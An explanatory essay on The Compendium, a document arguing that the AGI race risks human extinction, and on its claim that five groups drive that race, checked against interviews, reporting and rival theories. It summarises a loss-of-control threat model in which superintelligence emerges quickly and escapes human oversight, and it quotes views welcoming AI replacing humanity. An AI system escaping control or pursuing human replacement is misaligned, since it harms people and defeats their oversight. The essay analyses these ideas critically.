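# The Compendium and its claim that five groups drive the race to AGI

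## What is The Compendium, and who wrote it?

*The Compendium* is a long online document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Its authors are Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. They argue that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and that humanity will probably not survive if one of them succeeds. They say that five groups with different motives keep the race going, and that governments have to stop it.

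### Publication and format

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues announced The Compendium on 31 October 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. In the post's title, they called it "a full argument about extinction risk from AGI". They admitted that most of the points were old, but thought the debate lacked a single text that set out the whole worldview. They posted the same announcement on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety.

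The Compendium is meant for non-technical readers with no prior knowledge of AI, and neither forum is a place to find them. The authors went to both for criticism, and asked people who disagreed to point out where the argument stopped convincing them.

The authors described *The Compendium* as a "living document" that they would revise as they learned more and changed their minds. They planned to release numbered versions with minor updates in between, as programmers do. They had drafted a closing section for the first version on how the actions they recommend to readers would add up to preventing extinction, but they cut it because they could not get the point across well enough before their deadline.

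An early exchange about electricity illustrates how the authors handled revisions. In the chapter on the state of AI, they named power supply as the most likely thing to slow progress, and wrote that a data centre for training AI can use as much electricity as 1,000 average American households. A reader of the announcement calculated that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like the one the company xAI runs in Memphis, draws about 150 megawatts, as much as some 121,000 households, and that the authors' figure was about right only for the total energy used to train the original GPT-4. The authors replied that they would check the calculation and, if the reader was right, correct the text in the next minor version.

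The front page has also changed. In November 2024, the organisers of a webinar with two of the authors quoted its opening lines on Meetup. Those lines described "ideologically motivated groups" driving an arms race to AGI and "vying for the support of nations". By March 2026, Leahy and colleagues had rewritten them to refer to companies instead of groups and "smarter-than-human AIs" instead of AGI, and to describe nation states as "getting roped in too".

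The Compendium covers the current state of AI, how it could lead to catastrophe, technical safety work, governance, and the race to AGI. It ends with actions readers can take. Each section stands alone, so people can read the whole document or only the parts that interest them.

### The authors and their organisations

Behind the five names stand a company, Conjecture, and a campaign group, ControlAI.

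Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture when *The Compendium* came out, and Scammell was its chief operating officer. Leahy had founded the company with Alfour and others. The notes to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast episode with Leahy, describe Conjecture as an alignment company that wants to make AI systems "boundable and corrigible", meaning that there are known limits on what they can do and they stay open to correction. Leahy had also worked on building AI. Before Conjecture, he co-founded EleutherAI, an online community devoted to large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

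Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, was its executive director at the time and is now its chief executive. Shimi is a policy researcher there. ControlAI is a nonprofit in Britain and the United States, and its US tax status, 501(c)(4), is the category for groups that lobby. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. More than 100 lawmakers support its campaign in the British parliament, according to Miotti's biography on its website.

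Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, according to the hosts of Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. At least three of the five authors have now worked for ControlAI.

The two organisations were close from the start. Shortly before *The Compendium* appeared, ControlAI had published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan in three phases (safety, stability, flourishing) with Miotti as lead author. On Meetup, the webinar's organisers presented *The Compendium* as the larger picture behind that plan, explaining why governments should carry it out. ControlAI's web page *The Race to AGI* makes almost the same argument as *The Compendium* in a few hundred words.

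### Why they wrote it

Three weeks after publication, on 22 November 2024, Leahy discussed the document in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He stressed that it was a team project and that he had probably not contributed the most, though he decided to do it and then "roped everyone else in". He gave three reasons.

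The arguments about AI risk already existed, but they were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and he wanted them in one place. They were also hard for ordinary readers to follow. Specialists had written much of the material for one another, using jargon and philosophical assumptions that the arguments did not need.

Leahy's last reason was that some things about the social and political side of AI had, he thought, never been said clearly in public, because the people who could have said them had conflicts of interest or other reasons to keep quiet. He wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who want nobody to build AGI for now and people who warn of the danger but think it acceptable for the right company to go ahead. He argued that the two camps mistakenly think they are allies, and that if they do not know they disagree, they cannot coordinate and the confusion ends in betrayal.

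He thought he was well placed to do this. He told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that he could say what he liked and criticise anyone because "my money doesn't really depend on anyone."

He may well be right about who could punish him for speaking out, but the authors still had a stake in the argument. Leahy, Alfour and Scammell belonged to a company that worked on controllable AI, and such a company stands to gain if more people come to believe that the leading systems are uncontrollable. Miotti and Shimi's employer asks lawmakers for the same measures that The Compendium recommends. In the same interview, Leahy said that if the head of an oil company told him climate change was no great problem, he would not count this as evidence, since nobody who thought otherwise would hold the job. By that standard, the opinion of someone who directs a campaign against superintelligence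 is not evidence of danger either, so readers have to judge the arguments themselves.

### Three terms

The argument depends on three terms, and Leahy and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the first, AGI. At the start of their summary, they describe it as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans. Further down, they set the lower bar that their argument relies on, calling AI "functionally" AGI once it can do all the tasks a human can do on a computer. This test leaves out everything that needs a body, such as repairing a pipe or nursing a patient.

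*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human or human institution. ControlAI defines it as AI that surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity. The Compendium uses "godlike AI" for a still more capable system, one that could reshape matter and energy in ways that make human engineering look trivial.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. The Compendium's chapter on safety also includes the preferences and ethical principles of individuals and groups, and it requires alignment to hold in the world at large. Its alignment problem is therefore wider than getting a chatbot to follow instructions.

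### The argument in six steps

1. Progress in AI depends on resources and hardly at all on new scientific insight. Engineers do not write a modern AI system piece by piece. They grow it, in ControlAI's word, by feeding enormous amounts of data to a program that adjusts itself in response, and they need not understand the result in order to make the next one better. They need more chips, more electricity and more data. Money can buy all of these, and the large technology corporations have supplied it.

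2. If the trend continues, AI will be able to do every task that a human can do on a computer, and AI research is such a task. Sceptics reply that some part of human thought will resist automation. The authors answer that humanity has no formal theory of intelligence from which anyone could derive such a limit, so the only guide is observation, and AI has been passing human benchmarks faster and faster. ControlAI supports this with a point from history. Humans became more capable as a species through tools, through working in groups and through better methods, and AI developers already use all three.

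3. From there the growth to superintelligence is quick. An AGI that does AI research improves the very thing that does the research. Software also runs more cheaply and efficiently than a brain. In *The Compendium* the authors put the time from a system "about as smart as humanity" to one beyond every human scientific frontier at weeks or months.

4. Humans then lose control, and no malice is required. Leahy and colleagues compare the outcome with the Holocene extinction, the wave of species loss that humans have set off in the present geological epoch, mostly without wishing the species any harm. ControlAI's comparison is with ants that die when a contractor builds a house. As for fighting back, the authors turn to chess, where the Elo rating measures a player's strength. They put the odds of an average player, rated 1200, against a grandmaster at 2500 at one in a million. Against the best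 chess program, at 3600, the odds are essentially zero.

5. Alignment would prevent this, but it is too hard for the time available. People would have to find out what they value, reconcile the values of different cultures, religions and countries, and predict the side effects of what they ask for. ControlAI calls this a harder version of something humanity already does badly, which is keeping companies and governments useful to citizens. Leahy and colleagues expect it to take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize and billions or trillions of dollars. ControlAI puts current spending at a couple of hundred million and the time needed at decades. Could AI do the research instead? Humans would still have to check the results, and the authors liken that to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins.

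6. Humanity therefore has to stop the race and build institutions that can keep it stopped. ControlAI wants bodies with the authority to regulate frontier AI research, national and international, and points out that none exist. Leahy and colleagues speak of global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly". They think this is far off but possible, and they ask ordinary readers to help bring it about by talking about the risk and by contacting their political representatives.

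The last step leaves open whether anyone should ever build AGI. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked Leahy about this, he said the choice was not his to make. He would like a vote on it, like everyone else, and he thinks it is close to evil for one person to decide the matter by building AGI first. But he does not want any private corporation to build it in the foreseeable future.

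The first five steps are about the technology, and whether they hold doesn't depend on who builds it. The sixth is about people, because somebody has to give up the race. The Compendium says the people racing believe that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the main task of the age.

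## Who does The Compendium say is driving the AGI race?

In their written summary, Leahy and colleagues call the people behind the race "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals". The labels and names used below for the five groups come from Leahy's November 2024 interview with the Future of Life Institute and may differ from the wording of the document's chapter on the race.

### Why profit does not explain the race

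The interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that people who sell oil or tobacco want to earn money, while AGI companies also seem to want to create a beautiful world. Leahy agreed, and said a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst could not make sense of the race, because it has a deep ideological and even religious side.

He conceded that by the time of the interview, there was so much hype around AI that the economics had started to make sense. This narrows his claim quite a lot. It is mainly about how the race began, when investors had little reason to expect a return from AGI, so an investor who joined after ChatGPT for ordinary commercial reasons doesn't contradict it.

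### The five groups

Leahy finds the division useful but warned that it is imperfect and that the groups overlap. Even if it is useful, he may have put some of the people he names in the wrong groups.

*Utopists* believe that AGI can bring about a wonderful future for humanity, and that they must build it themselves because they are the good guys. Leahy puts Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei in this group, along with many people at OpenAI, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and effective altruists. He says the utopists started the race, and he considers them the biggest problem because utopia is so good that it can justify anything that gets them to AGI faster. He thinks ethical theories that judge actions by their results often go wrong this way, and gives the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder was a major donor to effective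 altruist causes.

Many effective altruists are also longtermists. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes longtermism as the belief that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. A longtermist may accept large sacrifices today for a good outcome from AGI. But the same belief can be a reason to stop developing AGI, since extinction would destroy that entire future.

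OpenAI's mission statement shows how easily the hope for a good future turns into a plan to build AGI. It was originally "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which a company could work towards without building AGI itself. In *Who's Involved?*, a list of companies that intend to build AGI or superintelligence, Aguirre notes that OpenAI's recent documents have changed the mission to building AGI "that is safe and benefits all of humanity".

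Leahy calls the *Big Tech* corporations ruthless and names Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He says some of the people who run them may believe in the coming utopia and some may not, but they understand that AI means power and they want more of it. These companies now supply most of the resources for the race, and The Compendium argues that resources decide it.

*Accelerationists* hold that technology is morally good in itself, so they think people should build every new technology and that anything standing in the way is bad. Leahy described them as basically libertarians and named no members. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* gives the example of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" attacked concerns such as "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He wrote there that if people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented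 are a form of murder.

That position differs somewhat from the one Leahy describes. Accelerationists who want AI because they predict it will save lives could change their minds if it turned out to cause deaths, but people who think technology cannot be bad would not have that reason to reconsider. Leahy did not say what accelerationists contribute to the race, but by his description they would oppose any law that slows it down.

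*Zealots* want AI to replace humanity. Some think AI would be a superior species, and others think humanity is evil and deserves to die. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls such people "AI successionists". Leahy said the group is small but includes prominent people, naming Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. He based his claim about Page on a conversation between Page and Elon Musk. In Leahy's telling, Musk said he did not want AI to eradicate humans, and Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone prejudiced in favour of their own species.

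*Opportunists* go wherever there is money and power. Leahy said they were in blockchain before and are now in AI, with no particular loyalty to AGI. He named nobody and did not seem very angry with them ("Hustle is a hustle").

The differences matter for anyone who wants to stop the race, because The Compendium's main argument doesn't work equally well on every group. A utopist who came to believe that AGI would kill everybody would have to give up the plan, since nobody would be left to enjoy the utopia. An opportunist might leave if the money ran out. A zealot could accept the whole argument and carry on, because zealots are content with human extinction.

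### How utopists and Big Tech merged

According to Leahy, the race started with utopists who ran small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the ideas but needed far more computing power than a small company can afford, so large corporations provided the money. Google backed DeepMind, Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon backed Anthropic. Leahy described a symbiosis in which the utopists and the corporations have, to some degree, merged into one entity.

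Leahy did not think the partnership was equal, and said Big Tech was "eating the utopists". He compared this to Microsoft's old strategy of "embrace, extend, extinguish", in which a company adopts a competitor's technology, adds to it, and then drives the competitor out. He thought Microsoft had got what it needed from OpenAI, had hired people to build its own AI, and was now trying to push OpenAI away. Docker had heard the opposite rumour, that OpenAI wanted to escape the deal by invoking a clause about having achieved AGI. Leahy replied that both were probably true and that outsiders did not understand the power struggle.

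Docker suggested that it might be better if Big Tech won, because companies focused on profit might take fewer risks and settle for selling a useful chatbot. Leahy's answers are a little hard to reconcile. He had just called Big Tech the more dangerous group because it is practical and driven by power, but he then said it would be good if the utopists were not in charge. He said Big Tech is "more evil, but it's more predictable", and that governments can regulate a predictable company more easily.

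He thinks the effect of a Big Tech takeover depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If AGI is a long way off, a takeover makes the situation safer. If AGI is close, as he believes, and the utopists have convinced the corporations of this, then people with enormous resources are pursuing the utopists' goal, which he considers the worst combination.

The utopists and the corporations can work together because both assume that whoever builds a superintelligence can tell it what to do, gain a decisive military and political advantage, and enforce their own vision of utopia on the world. Leahy called this the "dominance doctrine" in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (June 2025). He doesn't believe it, since nobody knows how to control such a system. He even called it the optimistic scenario, although he wouldn't trust any person or group with that much power.

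Two of his co-authors, Alfour and Miotti, later helped write *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues), which treats the doctrine more formally. It defines the dominance doctrine as the prediction that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. The paper sorts people by what they expect AI to do, whereas The Compendium's five groups are defined by what people want. A person who hopes to cure every disease and one who hopes to crush a competitor can both hold the dominance doctrine, which gives both a reason to hurry.

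Governments come next in this account. Leahy said that a faction around Anthropic, parts of the think tank RAND, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had begun to promote what it called an "entente" strategy. He described this as an attempt to convince the United States that it must reach AGI before China, and accused the people behind it of deceiving the government. In his view, the utopists had turned first to their own companies, then to Big Tech, and now to the state, all for the same dream. He said this last step was not really happening two years earlier.

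### One company, several groups

DeepMind shows how one organisation can combine several of these motives. It began as one of the small companies that, according to Leahy, utopists ran for ideological reasons. Google bought it in 2014, which in his scheme put it under Big Tech, a group he sees as seeking power. But the founders kept their aim. Aguirre quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that "part of the agreement" with Google was that DeepMind would pursue research into general AI.

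Larry Page, whom Leahy counts as a zealot, was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind. DeepMind therefore had utopists in its laboratory and a Big Tech owner run by a man who, if Leahy is right, did not mind the prospect of AI replacing humans. They could all agree to build more capable AI without agreeing about the future. Leahy did not name any accelerationists or opportunists at DeepMind, though any company that pays well in a boom will attract some people who come for the money.

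A person can apparently contribute to the AGI race while trying to prevent it from ending in catastrophe. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI also helped to launch DeepMind. He doesn't obviously fit into any of the five groups.

### Why the race keeps going

Leahy blames systems more than bad people. He told Docker that most bad things happen through power structures, orders or market forces, and that truly evil individuals are a small minority. Leahy, who is German, said that most Germans were and are fine people, but that bad systems lead to bad outcomes.

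The system he has in mind works by selection. Everyone in the race has an incentive to keep racing. If a company stops, someone who cares less about the danger takes its place. Similarly, employees who are worried enough to refuse to build AGI leave OpenAI or Anthropic, or never apply. The people who remain have found a reason to continue, whether or not anybody chose them for it.

If this is right, replacing one chief executive with a more cautious one would not help much, because the new one would face the same choice between racing and dropping out. Motives would also matter less than the division into five groups suggests, since competition would push companies forward whatever their leaders believed. The two parts of the account fit together best if ideology explains why people entered the race before there was much money in it, and selection explains why hardly anyone stops.

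### "If we don't build it, others will"

Docker, half joking, put the usual defence to Leahy: what if others are racing to build AGI before you? People who make this argument assume that someone will build AGI whatever they do, and that they would do it more safely, so they conclude that they should get there first. Leahy called it the main argument that people in the race make, and said these are "the exact people that are going to kill us".

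He did not call them irrational. He said that racing may be the sensible choice given the incentives each person faces, but that whoever makes that choice is still part of the cause. For example, two companies may each say that they must race because the other is racing. Each is right about the other, so both have an excuse to keep racing.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes it seem inevitable, as if another company will achieve it if one does not, and that such talk also gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

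The strength of the argument depends on the odds of keeping AGI under control. If somebody is certain to build AGI, and a careful company would have a 50 per cent chance of controlling it while a careless one would have a 10 per cent chance, then everyone is better off if the careful company wins. But if both chances are close to zero, as The Compendium says, it makes no difference who wins. Leahy adds that a company that builds AGI as fast as possible will have no time for safety, so racing would reduce the careful company's 50 per cent chance.

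Leahy used the same reasoning about China. He accepts that China is racing, but denies that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He said that if China races to AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner. If he is right, neither country gains by racing, even if the other has already started, or by breaking an agreement to stop. Someone who expects the winner to control its AGI will see a prisoner's dilemma, or something close to it. Leahy complained that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay in favour of an American lead, argued carefully that AGI was coming but dealt with alignment by saying that we would muddle through.

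Leahy also thinks racing could start a war. He compared the race to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Critics feared the Soviet Union might attack before the shield was finished, because afterwards its own missiles would be useless. Leahy said China would have a similar reason to act first if it believed the United States was about to get AGI and use it to destroy the Chinese state.

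If stopping alone only lets someone else take the lead, Leahy thinks the head of an AI company should call publicly for help. In Amodei's place, he said, he would not build AGI. He would tell the president that he could not stop on his own and that somebody had to stop everyone. He would also go to the United Nations and to every newspaper that would listen, found a political party, and win the unions' support. This is meant to deal with the selection problem, because a halt that applies to everybody does not let the least careful company take the lead.

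Docker objected that some company leaders had already approached the US government about working with it. Leahy did not think this counted because, in his view, they want to regulate themselves, make voluntary commitments and set the technical standards, and they still mean to build AGI. Hassabis has since gone somewhat further than voluntary commitments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed a standards scheme that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee.

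## Does the record bear out the five-group account?

Leahy's labels are claims about what particular people want. Some of those people have described their aims, and others have left a record of their decisions.

### The founders and the corporations

The founders of DeepMind fit the utopist label well. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, reports that they thought they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. They were not motivated by money either. Few people cared about AI when they started in 2010, and their first major investor, Peter Thiel, and his firm invested about $2.25 million. When they sold the company, they chose Google over Facebook, which offered them a bigger payout but refused their two conditions, which were a ban on military use and an independent board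 to oversee AGI.

Anthropic's early history also matches Leahy's account. Amodei disliked OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft because he thought it was making the company too commercial. He and some colleagues asked OpenAI's board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left when that failed. About 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later Anthropic came to depend on corporate money itself, accepting $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

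Leahy's description of Big Tech has less support. He says these companies understand that AI means power, but Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to invest, since OpenAI gave it a new way to build AI into its cloud computing service. Bill Gates, who no longer ran Microsoft day to day but kept in touch with it, doubted that large language models could work even after the company had put in another $2 billion. He wanted to see one pass an advanced biology test, and in August 2022 OpenAI showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. His earlier doubts are only weak evidence of what Microsoft believed, because he did not make the investment decisions, but they do not suggest that the company already understood what AGI would mean.

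### What did Page say to Musk?

Leahy calls Larry Page a zealot on the basis of a single conversation with Musk. The earliest published account of it is probably in *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a physicist who was there. Tegmark (2017) dates the conversation to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome was "almost certain to be good". Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior.

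Metz and colleagues spoke to two guests, one of whom may have been Tegmark. They report that more than 30 people attended the party and that some gathered to listen. In their version, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, tells much the same story in *The control key* (2023) but sets it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk and Page may have had the argument more than once. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk recalling talks with Page about AI safety while Musk was staying at Page's house. Musk said Page had called him a speciesist "at one point".

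Musk gave the harshest version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk had never told the story under oath before. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Page has not commented and that everything Musk said served his lawsuit.

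There is good evidence that Page used the word and looked forward to a future of digital minds. The claim that he would accept human extinction comes from Musk, who had fallen out with him and was suing for more than $150 billion. Tegmark describes Page as a "digital utopian" who expects a wonderful future and worries that "AI paranoia" will delay it. That description seems to fit Leahy's utopists at least as well as his zealots.

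### Who else wants AI to replace humanity?

Richard Sutton's own words support the label better. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. Tegmark heard him defend digital utopianism at a conference as early as January 2015. None of this is evidence about Jürgen Schmidhuber, the third person Leahy named, whose place on the list remains unverified.

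The Journal's essay called the view niche but reported that some influential people hold it. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel says it is not fringe. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so good that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, as were people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. A researcher at a major AI company told her it was okay if humans did not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

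Not everyone at the event agreed with its premise. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool, and some guests hoped to merge with machines and keep some version of humanity going. Samuel's reporting still supports Leahy's claim that the group is small and has prominent members, but it doesn't show that the group has made anybody build AGI faster.

The boundaries between the groups are less well supported, because people like Guillaume Verdon are both accelerationists and zealots. Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not live in human bodies. Marc Andreessen listed thinkers from this movement among his "patron saints". Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes Page's quarrel with Musk alongside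 a report that effective accelerationists do not care whether AI replaces humans.

Utopists can also be hard to tell from zealots. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. They hope that a well-behaved superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. *Why I am not a successionist* reports its author's impression that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI. If that impression is right, some of the people who work hardest to prevent extinction disagree with the zealots mainly about which AI should come next.

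Musk has become harder to place. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post to mean that AI should replace humans. Musk may only have meant that spreading superintelligence would be a fine legacy. Still, the post is surprising from someone who says he founded OpenAI because Page did not care enough about people.

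### Did Big Tech swallow the utopists?

In November 2024, Leahy said that Big Tech was absorbing the utopists and that Microsoft was trying to push OpenAI away. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are still separate companies and, along with Google, have the strongest public models. Musk gave a similar ranking at the trial, where he called xAI the smallest of the AI players, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Chinese models (Lopatto, 2026). Of the three corporations Leahy named, only Google is on that list, and it had already owned DeepMind for ten years when he made the forecast.

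OpenAI also found money elsewhere. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised it $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) cites a CNBC report that the last $22 billion or so arrived that December. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at roughly $730 billion. If Microsoft did want to push OpenAI away, OpenAI still didn't run short of money or lose its lead.

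SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, is also hard to place in one of the five groups. He might look like an opportunist because he runs an investment company, but Naked Capitalism describes his faith in a benign AI as evangelical.

Leahy was right that the utopists needed other people's money. OpenAI's founders realised by 2017 that advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. But Leahy wrongly expected whoever paid to take over. The only recent takeover among the companies discussed here is SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and Musk runs both.

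Two companies that Leahy associates with utopists are now at the front of the race, with far more money than they had in 2024. By his reasoning, this is bad news, because he thought Big Tech would be easier for governments to regulate than the utopists.

### States and Chinese developers

Leahy and colleagues predicted in their written summary that the race would soon "have the support of nations". But governments don't fit any of the five groups. A government may want AGI because it fears another state, without believing in utopia or caring about technology for its own sake.

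The AI companies Leahy named are also all American or British in origin, but Chinese companies have been competing for years. In 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction, and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million and he chose Google. More recently, according to Amadori and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive said that AGI is now the company's primary objective.

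Putting Alibaba and Baidu under Big Tech would only identify them as large technology companies, without explaining why they want AGI, which is what the five groups were meant to do.

### Other explanations of the race

The closest rival to Leahy's account comes from a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who argue that the race grew out of seven overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL. In *TESCREAL*, Torres lists them as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four are about remaking humans with technology, the runaway growth of machine intelligence and the spread of minds into space, and Rationalism is about reasoning well. Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to 19th-century Russian Cosmism and 20th-century eugenics.

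Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* presents this as an answer to why anyone is building AGI. Globaia adds in a note that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of their views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

Gebru and Torres's theory predicts that the people who build AGI and the people who fear it will come from the same circles, and they often do. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a rationalist leader best known for his warnings about AI, introduced DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to Thiel. The theory also predicts that utopists and zealots will want similar futures, a similarity the five-group account obscures by listing them separately. The theory is less useful for predicting who will build AGI and who will campaign against it, since Hassabis and Yudkowsky took opposite sides.

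Buddhism and AI Initiative's *Timeline of the AGI Movement* draws on the TESCREAL paper and The Compendium, and finds that they agree about the ideological history. But the TESCREAL paper tends to treat AGI as a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, while The Compendium says it is possible soon. This disagreement affects what to do about the race. If AGI is a fantasy, the main problem is the harm companies do while pursuing it, but if it is possible, they might build it.

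Aguirre's 2025 account relies less on ideology and more on the value of replacing human labour and on rivalry between nations. A machine that could do almost any job would be worth an enormous amount to its owner, and a government might want one simply because its rival was building one. If he is right, investors and states will join the race even if they don't share the ideology, and the race would continue if every utopist left it. Companies tend not to describe their aims this way. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people" and did not want to build entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, thinks Altman was trying to calm people worried about layoffs.

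The AI Now Institute treats AGI as a story that serves the industry. If that is right, we would expect companies to talk most about AGI when they need money or want governments to leave them alone. This explains some of what companies say today, but it fits less well with 2010, when hardly anyone was interested in AI and promising to build AGI was a poor way to attract investors.

Some critics suspect that Big Tech spreads the fear of extinction to make its products look powerful. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, examined this in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* and found that most Big Tech executives play down the risk. His finding supports Leahy's decision to separate Big Tech from the utopists, who often talk about extinction.

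The simplest explanation is that companies race because their competitors do, whatever anyone believes. If so, principles should give way under pressure. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Once large corporations began bidding for researchers, he decided he had no choice but to sell. Google hurried out its own chatbot after ChatGPT appeared, and its shares were still down 11 per cent three months after ChatGPT's release. Competition can explain both decisions without any role for zealots or utopists.

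But competition can't explain why there was a race to join in the first place, or why DeepMind's founders turned down Facebook's bigger offer. Nor does it explain why people so often started new companies out of distrust. Musk helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Page with AI, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic after it failed to remove Altman. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the last, and each gave the others another competitor to worry about. Leahy's description of utopists, who think they must build AGI because they are the good guys, explains this pattern better than any rival explanation, though competition better explains what happened afterwards.

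### Sorting people by what they predict

Amadori and colleagues sort people by their predictions, which avoids the problem of motives. They describe two doctrines besides the dominance doctrine. People who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose its power for good. Those who hold the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over much human work but do not expect it to end civilisation or give one country power over all the rest.

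The doctrines disagree first about whether AI will transform the world so completely that old limits on military and economic power no longer apply. Supporters of the replacement doctrine think it won't. The other two camps think it will, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

Amadori and colleagues also explain why people who hold the dominance doctrine are in a hurry. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems improve fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader could then use its AI to develop weapons that make a rival's defences useless. The paper quotes a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The same logic applies to governments, which the five-group account leaves out.

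It is also easier to check what people predict than what they want, because they often publish their predictions. Amadori and colleagues admit that the boundaries are blurry and that many experts hedge between doctrines.

Their scheme also has a gap, because it may put Leahy and a zealot under the same doctrine. Both can expect AI to replace humanity, but Leahy is trying to stop it and the zealot is looking forward to it. To tell them apart, one needs to know what they want.

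### How much do public statements show about motives?

People may adopt a belief because it makes their work easier to live with. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people seek ideas that make the replacement of humanity seem heroic or inevitable. If so, some people became zealots because they were already building AI, whereas in Leahy's account they build AI because they are zealots.

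Others seem to build AI without much of a motive of this kind. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule over humans permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but he thought nobody could stop this one, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. He wasn't promising a utopia and didn't want humanity replaced, so none of the five labels fits him unless he was simply there for the money. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun also describes varied motives among people building frontier AI, including genuine optimism for humanity.

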